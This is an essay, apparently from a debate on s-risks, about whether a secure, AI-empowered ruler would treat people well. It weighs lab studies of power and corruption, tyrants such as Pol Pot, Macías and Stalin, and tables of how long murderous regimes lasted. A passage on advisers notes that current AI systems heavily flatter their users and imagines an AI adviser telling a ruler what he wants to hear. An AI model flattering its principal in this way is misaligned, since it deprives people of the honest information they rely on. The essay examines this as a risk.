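Equatorial Guinea is some evidence against relying on this. Vaccinating children would have cost its government a tiny part of its oil revenue, but its vaccination rates were among the worst in the world. President Obiang had supporters to pay and coups to fear, so he was never as secure as the ruler the skeptics imagine, but it is hard to argue that he couldn't afford the vaccines.

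Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 cruel rulers in history, 90 were cruel because it was useful and 10 because they liked it. With unlimited wealth and safety, the 90 would no longer have a reason to torment anyone. But if 30 of those 90 cared nothing for their subjects, they wouldn't feed them either. The share of rulers who torment people would fall from 100% to 10%, but only 60% would be kind.

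A ruler who let everyone die would cause something close to extinction, and one who left them in poverty would add to the kind of suffering the world already has. For someone worried about s-risks, both are much less bad than torturing people on a vast scale forever. But the people a ruler had no use for would have nothing left to offer him, so they would depend on him caring about them at least a little.

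## Whether secure power makes a ruler kinder or crueller

A ruler who starts out caring very little about other people might care more after a few centuries in power, or he might stop caring altogether. Skeptics who think powerful people are only slightly worse than average expect most of them to improve. If so, a ruler's character when he takes power matters less than how he changes afterwards.

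### Fear, flattery and ignorance

The skeptic first argues that competition makes people worse. A king who lost his throne could expect his enemies to kill him and perhaps torture his family, so he had good reason to strike first. *How Tyrants Fall* describes the most powerful tyrants as "condemned to live their life in fear", which no amount of money or force can remove. Every ruler in history has had both power and danger, so some of the corruption commonly attributed to power may have been caused by danger.

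An AI-empowered ruler might be the first to escape that danger, because machines would guard him, he would have no rivals, and he might not grow old. Courtiers tell a king what he wants to hear because he can ruin them. An honest AI adviser would have no career to protect, so it could tell him which of his policies were starving people.

The skeptic's last step is that people change more over time than most of us assume, and that much of this change comes from their circumstances. The skeptic thinks people grow by hearing criticism when they feel safe and have honest advisers. The ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and he would probably ask the AI whether they had a point. Over centuries, a mildly well-meaning man would become a good one. The skeptic guesses that most rulers would end up letting everybody else live freely and well, while keeping enormous resources for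 their own projects.

The skeptic's claim that secure power "purifies" people means only that a ruler's beliefs and values would become more consistent. He would become more consistently kind or cruel, depending on which is stronger in him. The skeptic accepts this, so the argument offers no reassurance about a confirmed sadist. It applies to the much larger number of people who are a mixture of kindness and cruelty.

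A ruler with both empathy and sadism may not treat everyone moderately well, though, since he can be kind to most people and hate the rest. One critic argued that the balance between the two traits therefore matters much less than whom he cares about, and that people rarely learn to care about those who hate them, as many would hate a dictator. The skeptic hopes that long conversations with an AI would lead the ruler to care about more people. Another critic replied that he could just as easily come to care about fewer, if he spent centuries playing with people like dolls and grew more callous. Neither had any evidence, since nobody has lived for centuries.

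### Hatred that outlives its reasons

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Habryka thinks false beliefs about the world would rarely survive reflection. He argues that true beliefs are extremely useful and people know it, so almost nobody with an intact mind would choose to stay wrong about something that affected the whole future. In a reply to a reader, he admitted that his case would be harder to make if many people would rather keep their false beliefs, and wondered whether a simple survey could test this.

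Correcting a belief doesn't always remove the feeling that grew out of it. A religious ruler who learns that there is no hell might still want sinners punished, and build a hell for them. One reader thought that such a zealot might not need to give up his religion. With an AI that could remake the universe, he would be something like a god himself. If he had always believed that a god may send sinners to hell, he could conclude that he now had that right.

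This is a serious objection to relying on reflection. Thinking for a long time can expose contradictions, but a cruel set of beliefs doesn't have to contain any.

A similar difficulty affects the earlier disagreement about whether Hitler would keep his hatred because he enjoyed feeling superior. One reader pointed out that superiority is partly a matter of fact, and that a man who honestly asked himself whether he was superior might stop enjoying the feeling. The reader also noticed that people often flinch from such questions. If he flinched every time, even good evidence would be unlikely to weaken his hatred.

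### What the ruler learns first

The reply to the Putin essay from May 2026 describes a hypothetical Hitler who gains perfect knowledge and complete control over his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he learns that other things caused the troubles he blamed on the Jews. He drops his antisemitism and, out of embarrassment, erases everybody's memory of it. If the control comes first, he realises that his values might drift and is horrified that this could make him more like the Jews, so he makes his Nazi ideals permanent, and nothing he learns later can change them.

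Learning alone wouldn't produce two different Hitlers. Suppose a ruler thinks the odds are 8 to 1 that some group betrayed his country. He then gets two independent pieces of evidence, one of which is 4 times as likely if the group is innocent and the other 10 times as likely. An ideal reasoner multiplies the odds by each piece in turn:

8 × 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.2

The odds that the group is guilty are now 1 to 5, and they would be the same if the evidence had arrived in the opposite order. But if the ruler fixes his opinion in place after the first piece, his odds stay at 2 to 1 and he goes on hating innocent people. The order now matters because directly changing one's own mind is different in kind from learning something.

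A critic replied that this Hitler would be making a mistake by his own standards. If he hated the Jews only because he thought they caused harm, he would gain nothing by hating them after finding out that they didn't. That is true, but to avoid this mistake he would have to understand his own motives before he locked them in, and people are often wrong about why they hate someone. Another critic noted that coherent extrapolated volition, as originally described, is supposed to consider every path a person's thinking could take, including both of Hitler's. That answers the objection to the concept, but it wouldn't help the people living under an actual ruler, who would follow only one path.

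The skeptic doubts that many rulers would lock in their values, because they would give up the freedom to change their minds. Some people might want a weaker safeguard. The writer who invented the two Hitlers would want his present self to approve any major change to his values, though he worried that an evil and much cleverer future self could talk the present one into anything. The skeptic had thought of a trial period, in which a person makes a change, undoes it after a while, and lets the old self decide whether to repeat it. A short trial would catch an obvious blunder but would probably miss a gradual change, in which thousands of small, reasonable steps eventually made the person monstrous.

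It may seem that even a reluctant ruler would get round to reflecting eventually. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that he starts to think honestly about his values. The chance that he has started is about 63% after a century and more than 99% after five. But if there is also a 2% chance each year that he does something irreversible that rules it out, the chance that he reflects first is only

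1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 33%

and giving him more time can't raise it above that. The percentages are invented, but a critic in the debate made the same point without numbers. A ruler who could change his own mind at will might make some other strange request long before he asked to become wiser. He might also merge the AI into his own mind and lose the ordinary human ability to be persuaded by somebody else's argument.

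### Comfort as an obstacle

The same critic thinks that safety and pleasure make people complacent. Moral progress is often unpleasant, and people tend to attempt it when something in their lives has gone wrong. Some people with modern wealth and free time have devoted themselves to self-improvement, but many look for entertainment first, which might have surprised someone living centuries ago. An AI could give a ruler better entertainment than anyone has ever had.

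The critic also imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, never meets a difficulty unless he requests one, and never matures unless he thinks of asking to. He probably wouldn't grow into a good man. An adult who gains unlimited power is in a better position because other people could refuse him when he was a child, but nobody can refuse him once he has that power.

The skeptic answers that the ruler doesn't have to improve, because slightly more goodwill than ill will would be enough. This is reasonable, but it depends on the claim that most powerful people are already decent enough. Anyone who doubts that claim is relying on centuries of reflection to make the others decent.

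### Advisers and yes-men

The skeptic's argument relies heavily on the AI adviser, because it replaces the flatterers and remedies the ruler's own ignorance. The skeptic's opponent thinks no ruler would accept an honest adviser. The opponent argues that rulers have always liked yes-men, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic not restrict the government's use of its Claude AI models. A ruler with a flattering AI could lose touch with reality, seeing himself as ever more important and other people as less and less real.

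The skeptic concedes that today's AI systems flatter their users a lot, but expects the problem to shrink. An AI that could invent weapons and outwit rival states would have to be very good at telling truth from wishful thinking, so it wouldn't flatter by accident. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and remembering that he had asked would make it harder to believe, because ordinary self-deception works largely by going unnoticed. Someone bold enough to seize the world might also think it weak to order his own AI to lie to him.

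That last point seems optimistic. A ruler could tell the AI to be more tactful, or to stop bringing up a famine at dinner, without ever asking it to lie, and each request would feel sensible at the time. The skeptic also admits that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this tendency could lead a ruler to ask for flattery.

Even a truthful AI adviser would influence a ruler by choosing what to mention. It could point out that his order today contradicted what he said yesterday, and ask whether he wanted to resolve this. It could also tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism or became a Scientologist. The critic who raised this thinks today's AI systems got much of their outlook from the people who made them, and sees no reason why a ruler's AI would need to have the same outlook. Whoever trains the adviser may therefore have more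 influence over the ruler's eventual values than the ruler does.

A ruler also has to listen to good advice for it to help. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier experiments in which people who felt powerful tended to ignore advice and were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Many of those experiments only asked people to imagine or remember having power, so Bendahan's team gave participants actual power.

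### Students with a little power

Researchers recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader chose how to divide money with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points by making the follower lose 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points but made their followers lose 180 in total.

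Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% predicted chance of making a choice that hurt the group. The chance was 61% with three followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both.

These leaders were in some ways as secure as the ruler in the skeptic's argument. The followers couldn't retaliate or find out who had taken their money, and the leaders knew exactly how much harm each choice would do. They had no flatterers or rivals. They still took more when they had more power, which counts against the idea that fear and ignorance cause most abuses.

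But the experiment changed more than power. The researchers kept the ratio of the leader's gain to the followers' total loss constant, so a leader with three followers took only a third as much from each and may have felt less guilty. The fourth option was also much more tempting, so some leaders may have been no worse than the rest and simply had more to gain.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked students beforehand what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers told the leaders this. The 168 leaders then made decisions over 15 rounds, during which 72 of them gained more power. Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. The effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone.

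Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's choice with a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

U = L + l·x − c·max(x − n, 0)

U is the leader's satisfaction, L is his starting pay, and x is how far he goes in helping himself at the followers' expense. Each unit of x brings him l in money. Other people consider x acceptable up to n, and he feels guilt c for each unit beyond that. He goes past n if l is greater than c. The researchers assume that power lowers c because it shields people from social norms and from seeing what they do to others.

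Abundance would lower l almost to zero, because a man who owned the galaxy would gain almost nothing by taking one more planet. Even faint guilt could then stop him, which supports the skeptic. For a sadist, however, the formula needs another term, s, for the pleasure he gets from each unit of harm. He goes past n if l + s is greater than c, and wealth does not reduce s. If power also weakens his guilt, he becomes more dangerous as he becomes more secure.

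Other researchers have found that the effect of power depends on who has it. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) combines a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. It reports that when people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral matters little to how they see themselves, acted more selfishly, while those with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly. Power seemed to make the first group less alert to moral questions and the second group more alert.

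This fits the skeptic's view that power can bring out the good in good people, though it is discouraging about everyone else. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty did not protect leaders, but the two studies measured different traits, so both results could be right. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, that leaders with power over more followers used less principled moral reasoning.

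None of these experiments measured a wish to humiliate anyone. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, came closer. They told 213 undergraduates that each was working with a partner at an imaginary consulting firm. Some had an admired job producing ideas, and others had a menial job that they were told other students looked down on. Each student chose from ten tasks that the partner would have to do to enter a draw for $50. Five of the tasks were demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times. Half the students had real power over their partners, while the other half knew that the partner could remove them from the draw in return.

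Powerful students with the despised job chose 1.12 demeaning tasks on average, compared with 0.67 for powerful students with the admired job. That difference is less than half a task, and one of the five "demeaning" tasks, counting backwards from 500 in sevens, is more tedious than humiliating. Status made no clear difference among students whose partners could retaliate. Still, the result suggests that safety from retaliation can let people act on resentment.

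An AI-empowered ruler could have total power but very little respect from others. A reader of the debate pointed out that many rich people are safe from physical harm but still worry about what others think of them. The skeptic replied that this is much less stressful than expecting torture after a coup, and that the easiest way to win admiration is to give people good lives. A ruler who already felt despised might not believe that good treatment would win people over. He could also have the AI make everybody admire him, which would end his resentment but take away their freedom to think.

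The students in these experiments had power over small sums for less than an afternoon, while researchers recorded their choices. The results are fairly good evidence that a little unaccountable power makes many people more selfish at first. But they can't show what happens after the novelty wears off, and the skeptic's claim is about how rulers behave over centuries.

### Rulers who lost their restraints

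In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, Glad (2002) examines several ancient tyrants and three modern ones to explain why such men often undermine themselves after winning power. She thinks the best explanation is severe narcissism combined with a weak conscience. These traits may give a man some advantages as he rises, but once he consolidates power, he loses touch with reality and starts acting on fantasies he once had to hold in check. His plans then go wrong, and he becomes more paranoid.

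A library record for the article lists Stalin, Hitler and Saddam Hussein as subjects. Saddam was already violent as Iraq's second in command, and he had helped build its security services. Within a week of becoming president in July 1979, he had a party meeting filmed while guards led alleged traitors out of the hall one by one. He made senior colleagues join the firing squads. The next year he invaded Iran, starting an eight-year war that nearly ruined Iraq.

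A skeptic can accept all of this and blame the paranoia on rivals and the disasters on bad advice, since Saddam had many rivals and hardly anyone who dared to correct him. An AI could fix both problems. But the ruler's fantasies would still be his own, and if Glad is right that power turns fantasies into plans, a ruler who could do anything would act on more of them. Her cases are all tyrants who went too far, so they can't show how many rulers gained the same freedom and behaved well.

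Hereditary rulers, like the serf owners who inherited their estates, are a better test of what power does. One commenter looked at some hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure and thought that about half ruled fairly well, while the rest neglected the common people and let the nobles around them take over. Another reader was suspicious of this, because subjects have always had reasons to say that the king was good and his advisers had deceived him, such as that blaming the advisers was a safer way to complain.

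Inheriting a throne didn't guarantee mildness. Ivan the Terrible became ruler of Moscow at the age of three. In the winter of 1564 to 1565 he left the city and agreed to return only if he could punish traitors as he pleased, without interference from the nobles or the Church. He created a private force to hunt his enemies, and in 1570 it killed thousands of people in Novgorod. His cruelty grew when the restraints on him fell away, but his fear of treason had also grown after one of his leading commanders defected in 1564, so we can't separate the effect of power from the effect of danger in his case.

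Denmark's kings had almost unlimited legal power from the 1660s until 1848 and faced much less danger. None of them ruled the Danes by terror. In 1733 one king tied peasants to the estates they worked on, and a later government under the same dynasty freed them in 1788. The last absolute king gave up his power without a civil war over it. The skeptic would probably hope for a record like this, but the kings still depended on officials and had grown up among people who expected them to behave like Christian gentlemen.

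The same kings also ruled sugar islands in the Caribbean, where enslaved Africans did the work. A code the governor issued there in 1733 allowed the authorities to punish runaways by cutting off a leg. By 1848, nearly two centuries of secure rule had made the kings fairly gentle with their subjects at home, but the people enslaved on the islands gained their freedom only by revolting that year.

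## How long the most murderous regimes lasted and what ended them

Even a very cruel ruler can do only limited harm if he soon loses power. Skeptics take some comfort from how quickly the most notorious tyrannies fell. Hitler's regime lasted twelve years, and Pol Pot ruled Cambodia for less than four. If mass murder tends to bring a regime down, a sadist who took over the world might not stay in power for long.

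In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan uses "totalitarian" for regimes that tried to remake human behaviour by force, chiefly Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Mao's China. He agrees that the main ones didn't last very long, but asks whether this was "inherent or accidental". If it was inherent, nobody needs to worry much about a totalitarian world that lasts forever, but if the rulers were merely unlucky or careless, a later ruler could avoid their mistakes.

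The duration of murderous rule depends partly on whether we measure the whole regime, its worst ruler's time in power, or the periods of mass death. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years and Stalin dominated it for about 25, but many of his victims died in a few short periods, such as the famine of 1932–33 and the executions of 1937–38.

### Eleven regimes

Estimates of how many people these regimes killed vary widely, mainly because people count different things. The historian Timothy Snyder, writing in the New York Review of Books in 2011, estimated that Nazi Germany deliberately killed about 11 million noncombatants and Stalin's government about 6 million. Caplan cites broader counts of 25 million for the Nazis and 20 million for the Soviets, and 65 million for Mao's China. For Cambodia, a BBC account in Macau Daily Times' *This day in history* gives 1.7 million. According to the history website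 PHDN, the government Vietnam installed afterwards claimed three million, but that government had an obvious reason to prefer a high number. BlackPast's *Francisco Macias Nguema* puts the dead in Equatorial Guinea at nearly 80,000, out of a population of 300,000 to 400,000.

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that between 664,000 and 1.2 million Armenians died in the Ottoman genocide. Human Rights Watch counted at least 500,000 dead in Rwanda, and a later government census found more than a million. For Uganda under Idi Amin, the International Commission of Jurists estimated 80,000 to 300,000 deaths, while exile groups claimed 500,000. The demographers Goodkind and West estimated that the North Korean famine of the 1990s killed 600,000 to a million people, though others have put the toll as high as three million. A UN inquiry concluded in 2014 that hundreds of thousands more had died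 in the country's prison camps.

| Regime | Start | End | Deaths | Source | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge (Cambodia) | Apr 1975 | Jan 1979 | 1.7–3 million | Macau Daily Times; PHDN | Vietnamese invasion |
| Nazi Germany | Jan 1933 | May 1945 | 11–25 million | Snyder; Caplan | Defeat in the Second World War |
| Ottoman government | Jan 1913 | Oct 1918 | 0.7–1.2 million | Holocaust Memorial Museum | Defeat in the First World War |
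| Rwanda's interim government | Apr 1994 | Jul 1994 | 0.5–1.1 million | Human Rights Watch; Rwandan government | Defeat by rebels |
| Amin (Uganda) | Jan 1971 | Apr 1979 | 80,000–500,000 | Commission of Jurists; exile groups | Tanzanian invasion |
| Macías (Equatorial Guinea) | Oct 1968 | Aug 1979 | Tens of thousands, up to 80,000 | BlackPast | Coup by his nephew |
| Bokassa (Central African Republic) | Jan 1966 | Sep 1979 | Probably hundreds | No reliable count | French troops |
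| Congo Free State | 1885 | 1908 | 1–10 million | Historians' guesses | Belgium took over the colony |
| Stalin | About 1928 | Mar 1953 | 6–20 million | Snyder; Caplan | Natural death |
| Mao | Oct 1949 | Sep 1976 | 20–65 million | Low famine estimates; Caplan | Natural death |
| Kim dynasty (North Korea) | Sep 1948 | Still in power | 1–3 million | Goodkind and West; UN inquiry | – |

Caplan's 20 million covers the whole Soviet period, so it is a generous upper limit for Stalin. The figures for Mao and the Kims are mostly famine deaths, and would be much lower if they counted only deliberate killing.

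The next table separates the three durations, in years.

| | Regime | Ruler | Mass killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Nazi Germany | 12.3 | 12.3 | 5.7 |
| Ottoman government | 5.7 | 5.7 | About 2 |
| Rwanda's interim government | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Amin | 8.2 | 8.2 | About 8 |
| Macías | 10.8 | 10.8 | About 10 |
| Bokassa | 13.7 | 13.7 | Scattered |
| Congo Free State | 23 | 23 | About 15 |
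| Stalin | 74 | 25 | About 23, in bursts |
| Mao | 77 so far | 27 | About 20, in bursts |
| Kim dynasty | 78 so far | 26 on average so far | Decades |

The worst killing sometimes stopped while the same people were still in charge. The Ottoman government had killed or deported most of its Armenian subjects by the end of 1916, two years before it fell. In the early 1960s, China's leaders retreated from the policies behind the Great Leap famine, and Mao lived until 1976. But in Cambodia and Germany, the killing went on until foreign soldiers arrived.

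### The average murderous ruler

The eleven entries in the ruler column add up to 155.7 years, so the average tenure is

155.7 / 11 ≈ 14 years

This treats every regime as equally important, although Bokassa probably killed hundreds of people and Mao tens of millions. To find out how long the killer of a typical victim held power, we can multiply each ruler's tenure by the number of deaths, add up the results, and divide by the total number of deaths. With the midpoint of each range, in millions, that gives

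1,890 / 85.4 ≈ 22 years

The answer is about 21 years with the lowest estimate for every regime and 22 with the highest.

| Average duration in years | Each regime counts once | Weighted by deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers, all eleven cases | 14 | 22 |
| Rulers, without Stalin and Mao | 12 | 14 |
| Regimes, all eleven cases | 28 | 56 |
| Regimes, without the Soviet Union and China | 17 | 17 |

Stalin and Mao account for nearly two thirds of the deaths on this list. Both ruled for a quarter of a century and died of old age. Pol Pot and Hitler fell quickly, but they were not typical of the rulers under whom most of the victims lived.

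For comparison, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) collected data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 for *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. They distinguish the fall of a leader from the fall of the group he belongs to. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Sadat, for example, another officer from his inner circle took over and the regime carried on. Dictators in the data lasted about seven years on average before someone removed them, and regimes lasted about twice as long. The murderous rulers and their regimes therefore both lasted about twice as long as usual.

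This comparison is unfair to the skeptics, because killing a million people usually takes time. A ruler with Stalin's intentions whose colleagues removed him after six months would not be on the list. Another bias favors the skeptics, because we know most about the murderous regimes that fell, and these may seem more typical than they are. Caplan points out that scholars could study Nazi crimes freely from 1945 but had to wait until the 1990s to document most Soviet ones.

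Geddes and her colleagues also calculate how often dictators lose power in a given year, leaving out natural deaths and foreign invasions. The rate is about 5% for monarchs and 16% to 20% for military dictators. The rulers in the table, counting the three Kims separately, held power for about 208 years in total. Only two of them, Macías and the head of Rwanda's interim government, lost power to their own countrymen, a rate of about 1% a year. Two cases are far too few for a precise estimate, and the list favours rulers who survived. But nothing in the list suggests that mass murderers are more likely than other dictators to be removed by their own countrymen.

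### Why revolutions last

Many of the worst atrocities of the twentieth century happened under revolutionary governments, which tend to be unusually hard to remove. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) counted 355 autocracies since 1900. Twenty of them began in a social revolution, which they define as a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrowing the old government and then trying to transform society by force. About 71% of these revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the other autocracies.

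If the risk of collapse were the same every year, those figures would mean that 1.1% of revolutionary regimes and 5.4% of other autocracies collapsed annually. The difference remains after Levitsky and Way allow for economic growth, oil wealth and the type of regime. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, an earlier article by Lachapelle, Levitsky, Way and a colleague, examined all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. It found that revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and the others 15, according to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020).

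Levitsky and Way attribute this to the violence that follows a revolution. A new government seizes property or attacks religion, which provokes a civil war or a foreign invasion. Some governments lose. Those that win have leaders who are afraid to break ranks and an army that the revolutionaries built themselves, and most of the organisations that could have opposed them are gone.

A few days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Stalin withdrew to his country house. He had ignored repeated warnings of the attack and murdered many of his best officers. By one account, he was sitting alone in the dark when other party leaders came to see him, and he seemed to expect them to arrest him. They left him in charge. Stalin later said that any other government would have collapsed after losing so much territory.

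Levitsky and Way's work is strong evidence against the idea that murderous regimes are too unstable to last, but it doesn't show that murder kept them in power. Cuba's revolutionary government has ruled since 1959 without purging its leadership, so a regime can benefit from a common enemy and a loyal army without killing millions. Nazi Germany and North Korea aren't on Levitsky and Way's list of twenty revolutionary regimes. Hitler took office through the existing institutions, and the German state never collapsed.

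Most revolutionary regimes that fell quickly had provoked a war and lost it. Levitsky and Way call this the "radical path to early death", and their examples include Cambodia.

### Cambodia, 1979

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement under Pol Pot, captured Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975. They abolished money and marched city dwellers into the countryside to grow rice. Their economic plan required three tonnes of rice per hectare, more than twice the usual harvest. Local officials who fell short handed over grain anyway, and the people who had grown it went hungry. The economy was in ruins within a couple of years, but no popular uprising came close to overthrowing the government.

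The leaders then turned on their own movement. In 1977, Pol Pot relied on Ta Mok, the party chief in the south-west, to get rid of his opponents in the party. Facts and Details' *Decline of the Khmer Rouge and Their Ouster by the Vietnamese* describes how Ta Mok's men purged the eastern, northern and western zones from February of that year and the north-western zone four months later. The purges grew worse after a supposed coup attempt in August. It is hard to know how serious any plot was, because Pol Pot's foreign minister, Ieng Sary, admitted years later that the regime had invented conspiracies to justify its purges.

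Meanwhile, Cambodian forces were raiding villages in Vietnam, a country with about seven times as many people and one of the most experienced armies in the world. Country Studies' *The Fall of Democratic Kampuchea* records as many as 1,000 Vietnamese civilian casualties in September 1977. Vietnam counterattacked the next month with 20,000 soldiers, met stronger resistance than expected, and sent another 58,000 in December. Vietnam withdrew in January 1978, apparently believing it had taught Cambodia a lesson, while Pol Pot announced a victory even greater than the capture of Phnom Penh.

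China sent Pol Pot armoured vehicles and artillery, and his raids on Vietnam continued. Vietnam decided to support a rebellion inside Cambodia and found willing recruits in the eastern zone, where party members had good reason to fear they would be purged next. Several of the men who later governed Cambodia, including Hun Sen, had been Khmer Rouge officers there and had fled to Vietnam to escape the purges.

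On Christmas Day 1978, 120,000 Vietnamese soldiers and 20,000 Cambodian rebels invaded Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge had massed their troops in Svay Rieng province, where they expected the main attack. 20th Century Wars' *December 25, 1978* describes how the Vietnamese went around them, took Takeo province and drove their tanks down the open road to the capital. Phnom Penh fell on 7 January, two weeks after the invasion.

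The Khmer Rouge fell more because they attacked Vietnam than because they murdered Cambodians. Vietnam had tolerated the mass murder for years, and attacks on its own villages for a while, before it invaded. Other governments were hardly more concerned. China attacked Vietnam in February 1979 to punish it for the invasion, and the United Nations let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. But the Khmer Rouge's purges did make their defeat easier, because they drove experienced soldiers to defect to Vietnam and gave Vietnam people to install as a new government.

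A more cautious Pol Pot could probably have stayed in power much longer. He had no serious rival left, he had a powerful ally in China, and he was only 53 when Vietnam captured Phnom Penh in 1979.

### Equatorial Guinea, 1979

Francisco Macías Nguema was elected president of Equatorial Guinea in 1968. The International Commission of Jurists' *The Trial of Macías in Equatorial Guinea* (1979) describes how he removed every limit on his power. After a failed plot in March 1969, he had many of his former allies in the independence movement murdered or imprisoned. In 1971 he took over the powers of the legislature and the courts, and a new law made threatening to kill him a capital offence. The next year he became president for life.

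Macías's militia, the "Youth on the March with Macías", could arrest people for missing a rally in his praise. Guards received rewards for killing political prisoners. After Nigeria brought home thousands of its citizens from the cocoa plantations because of low pay and violence, Macías forced 25,000 of his own people to work in their place for a food ration. According to BlackPast, he banned ocean fishing so that he could destroy boats people might use to escape.

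The regime also killed people close to Macias Nguema. By 1977, it had killed more than 65% of the members of the national legislature and at least ten people who had served as ministers. According to *Equatorial Guinea and the curse of Macias Nguema Biyogo*, a column in the Daily Monitor newspaper, he governed in his last years from his home village, where ministers had to come and ask him for money, and a few of them never left alive.

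Macías's nephew, Teodoro Obiang, was vice-minister of defence and military governor of the island where the capital stands, and had served the regime throughout the worst of the killing. According to the column, Obiang sent six men to ask for his unit's pay in 1979, and Macías had them shot. Obiang overthrew him on 3 August that year. Macías reportedly burned 100 million dollars before he fled, and soldiers soon caught him with another four million in his car. A military tribunal tried him in late September, and a firing squad shot him within hours of the verdict.

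Macías's cruelty clearly helped to end his regime. He had killed so many of his associates that even a relative with a high post couldn't feel safe. Skeptics hope tyrants will fall this way, by making so many enemies that nobody is left to protect them. But his fall took nearly eleven years, and by then he had killed up to about a fifth of the population. The legislators' deaths had not brought him down. He fell only after he threatened a man who commanded soldiers, and he might have survived if he had paid those soldiers.

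Obiang has now ruled for 47 years, more than four times as long as his uncle, Macías. The Commission of Jurists observed at the time that many refugees were afraid to come home, because Obiang had held high office under Macías and few of the others responsible for the terror faced trial. It is debatable whether the regime ended at all. Geddes and her colleagues treat a coup as a change of leader, rather than of regime, if the new ruler comes from the same inner circle. By that standard, the regime that began under Macías in 1968 has lasted 58 years, although the mass killing ended in 1979.

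### Cruelty, war and bad policy

Foreign defeat removed the Ottoman government, Hitler, Pol Pot, Amin and Bokassa, who together account for about 25% of the deaths in the table (again using midpoints). Stalin and Mao, who account for about 65%, ruled until they died. Macías is the only ruler whom his own circle overthrew, and he accounts for less than 0.1%. Rwanda's rebels, many of whom had grown up in exile in Uganda, defeated a government responsible for about 1%. The remaining deaths occurred in the Congo, which Leopold gave up under pressure, and under the Kims, whose regime still exists.

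Most of the foreign defeats followed from the regime's own decision to attack another country. The Ottomans attacked Russian ports in 1914, before the Armenian genocide began. Amin sent his army into Tanzania in 1978, and Tanzania's army drove it back to Kampala. Hitler invaded most of Europe and then declared war on the United States. Caplan notes that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and that his generals would have preferred a less aggressive policy. He thinks that with such a policy Hitler would have remained dictator for life.

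Bokassa and Leopold are better examples of rulers whose cruelty helped end their rule. In April 1979, Bokassa's guards killed dozens of schoolchildren after protests against compulsory uniforms. France had supported him for years and helped pay for his coronation as emperor, but the killings made him an embarrassment. French troops overthrew him that September while he was visiting Libya. Leopold had to hand the Congo over to the Belgian state after missionaries and campaigners publicized the atrocities there. In both cases, people outside the ruler's control heard about the cruelty, objected to it and had some way of stopping him.

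Bad policy did little to bring these regimes down. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death. Starving people are usually too weak and frightened to overthrow a government. Reforms began when conditions were comparatively good, and Caplan thinks totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it.

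Cruelty can still cause the mistakes that lead to defeat. Mao's officials were afraid to report hunger, and Caplan cites the same fear of giving bad news as one reason for blunders such as Stalin's failure to prepare for the German invasion. Glad's study of tyrants, which attributes their downfall to severe narcissism, also suggests that aggression and cruelty may have a common cause.

Fear of punishment may add to the danger. Geddes and her colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators (those who rule without a party or army strong enough to restrain them) were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing office, compared with 37% of dictators in regimes run by a strong party. They connect this to other research finding that dictators who fear such a fate are more likely to start wars. A ruler responsible for a million deaths has a great deal to fear, so he may risk a war that a milder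 dictator would avoid.

The skeptics are therefore partly right. A ruler who commits mass murder may also be the kind who starts a war he can't win, as several of these men did. But this protects the world only as long as someone else is strong enough to defeat him.

### A world ruler who doesn't grow old

Caplan thinks the main weakness of totalitarian regimes was succession. Stalin and Mao faced no serious threat while they lived, but the men who eventually followed them were less committed to terror. Many senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world to prevent this, but then it would miss new ideas, fall behind its neighbours and become easy to conquer.

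North Korea is the best test of this argument. The Kims kept their people isolated and very poor, and they have passed power from father to son twice. A reader of Caplan's Econlib summary of the chapter (2005) commented that dynasties usually decline because a formidable founder has less formidable children, and wondered whether cloning might fix that. The Kim dynasty has so far held power without cloning. Caplan expected a hermit kingdom's neighbours to overwhelm it in the long run, but North Korea has nuclear weapons and a border with China, so an invasion would be extremely dangerous, and foreign defeat is already a less reliable way to end such a regime than it was in 1945.

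A world government would make that remedy impossible. Its officials would have no freer country to compare their own with, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind any other country. Caplan also finds it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power today if medicine had kept them in peak condition.

The remaining danger to such a ruler would come from inside, and Caplan expects technology to reduce that danger too. He thinks better surveillance wouldn't make much difference, because the Soviet Union after Stalin already kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. A regime has more to fear from secret doubters in its own leadership. Brain scans might expose them, and genetic screening might keep them out. An AI-empowered ruler could go further and do without human officials.

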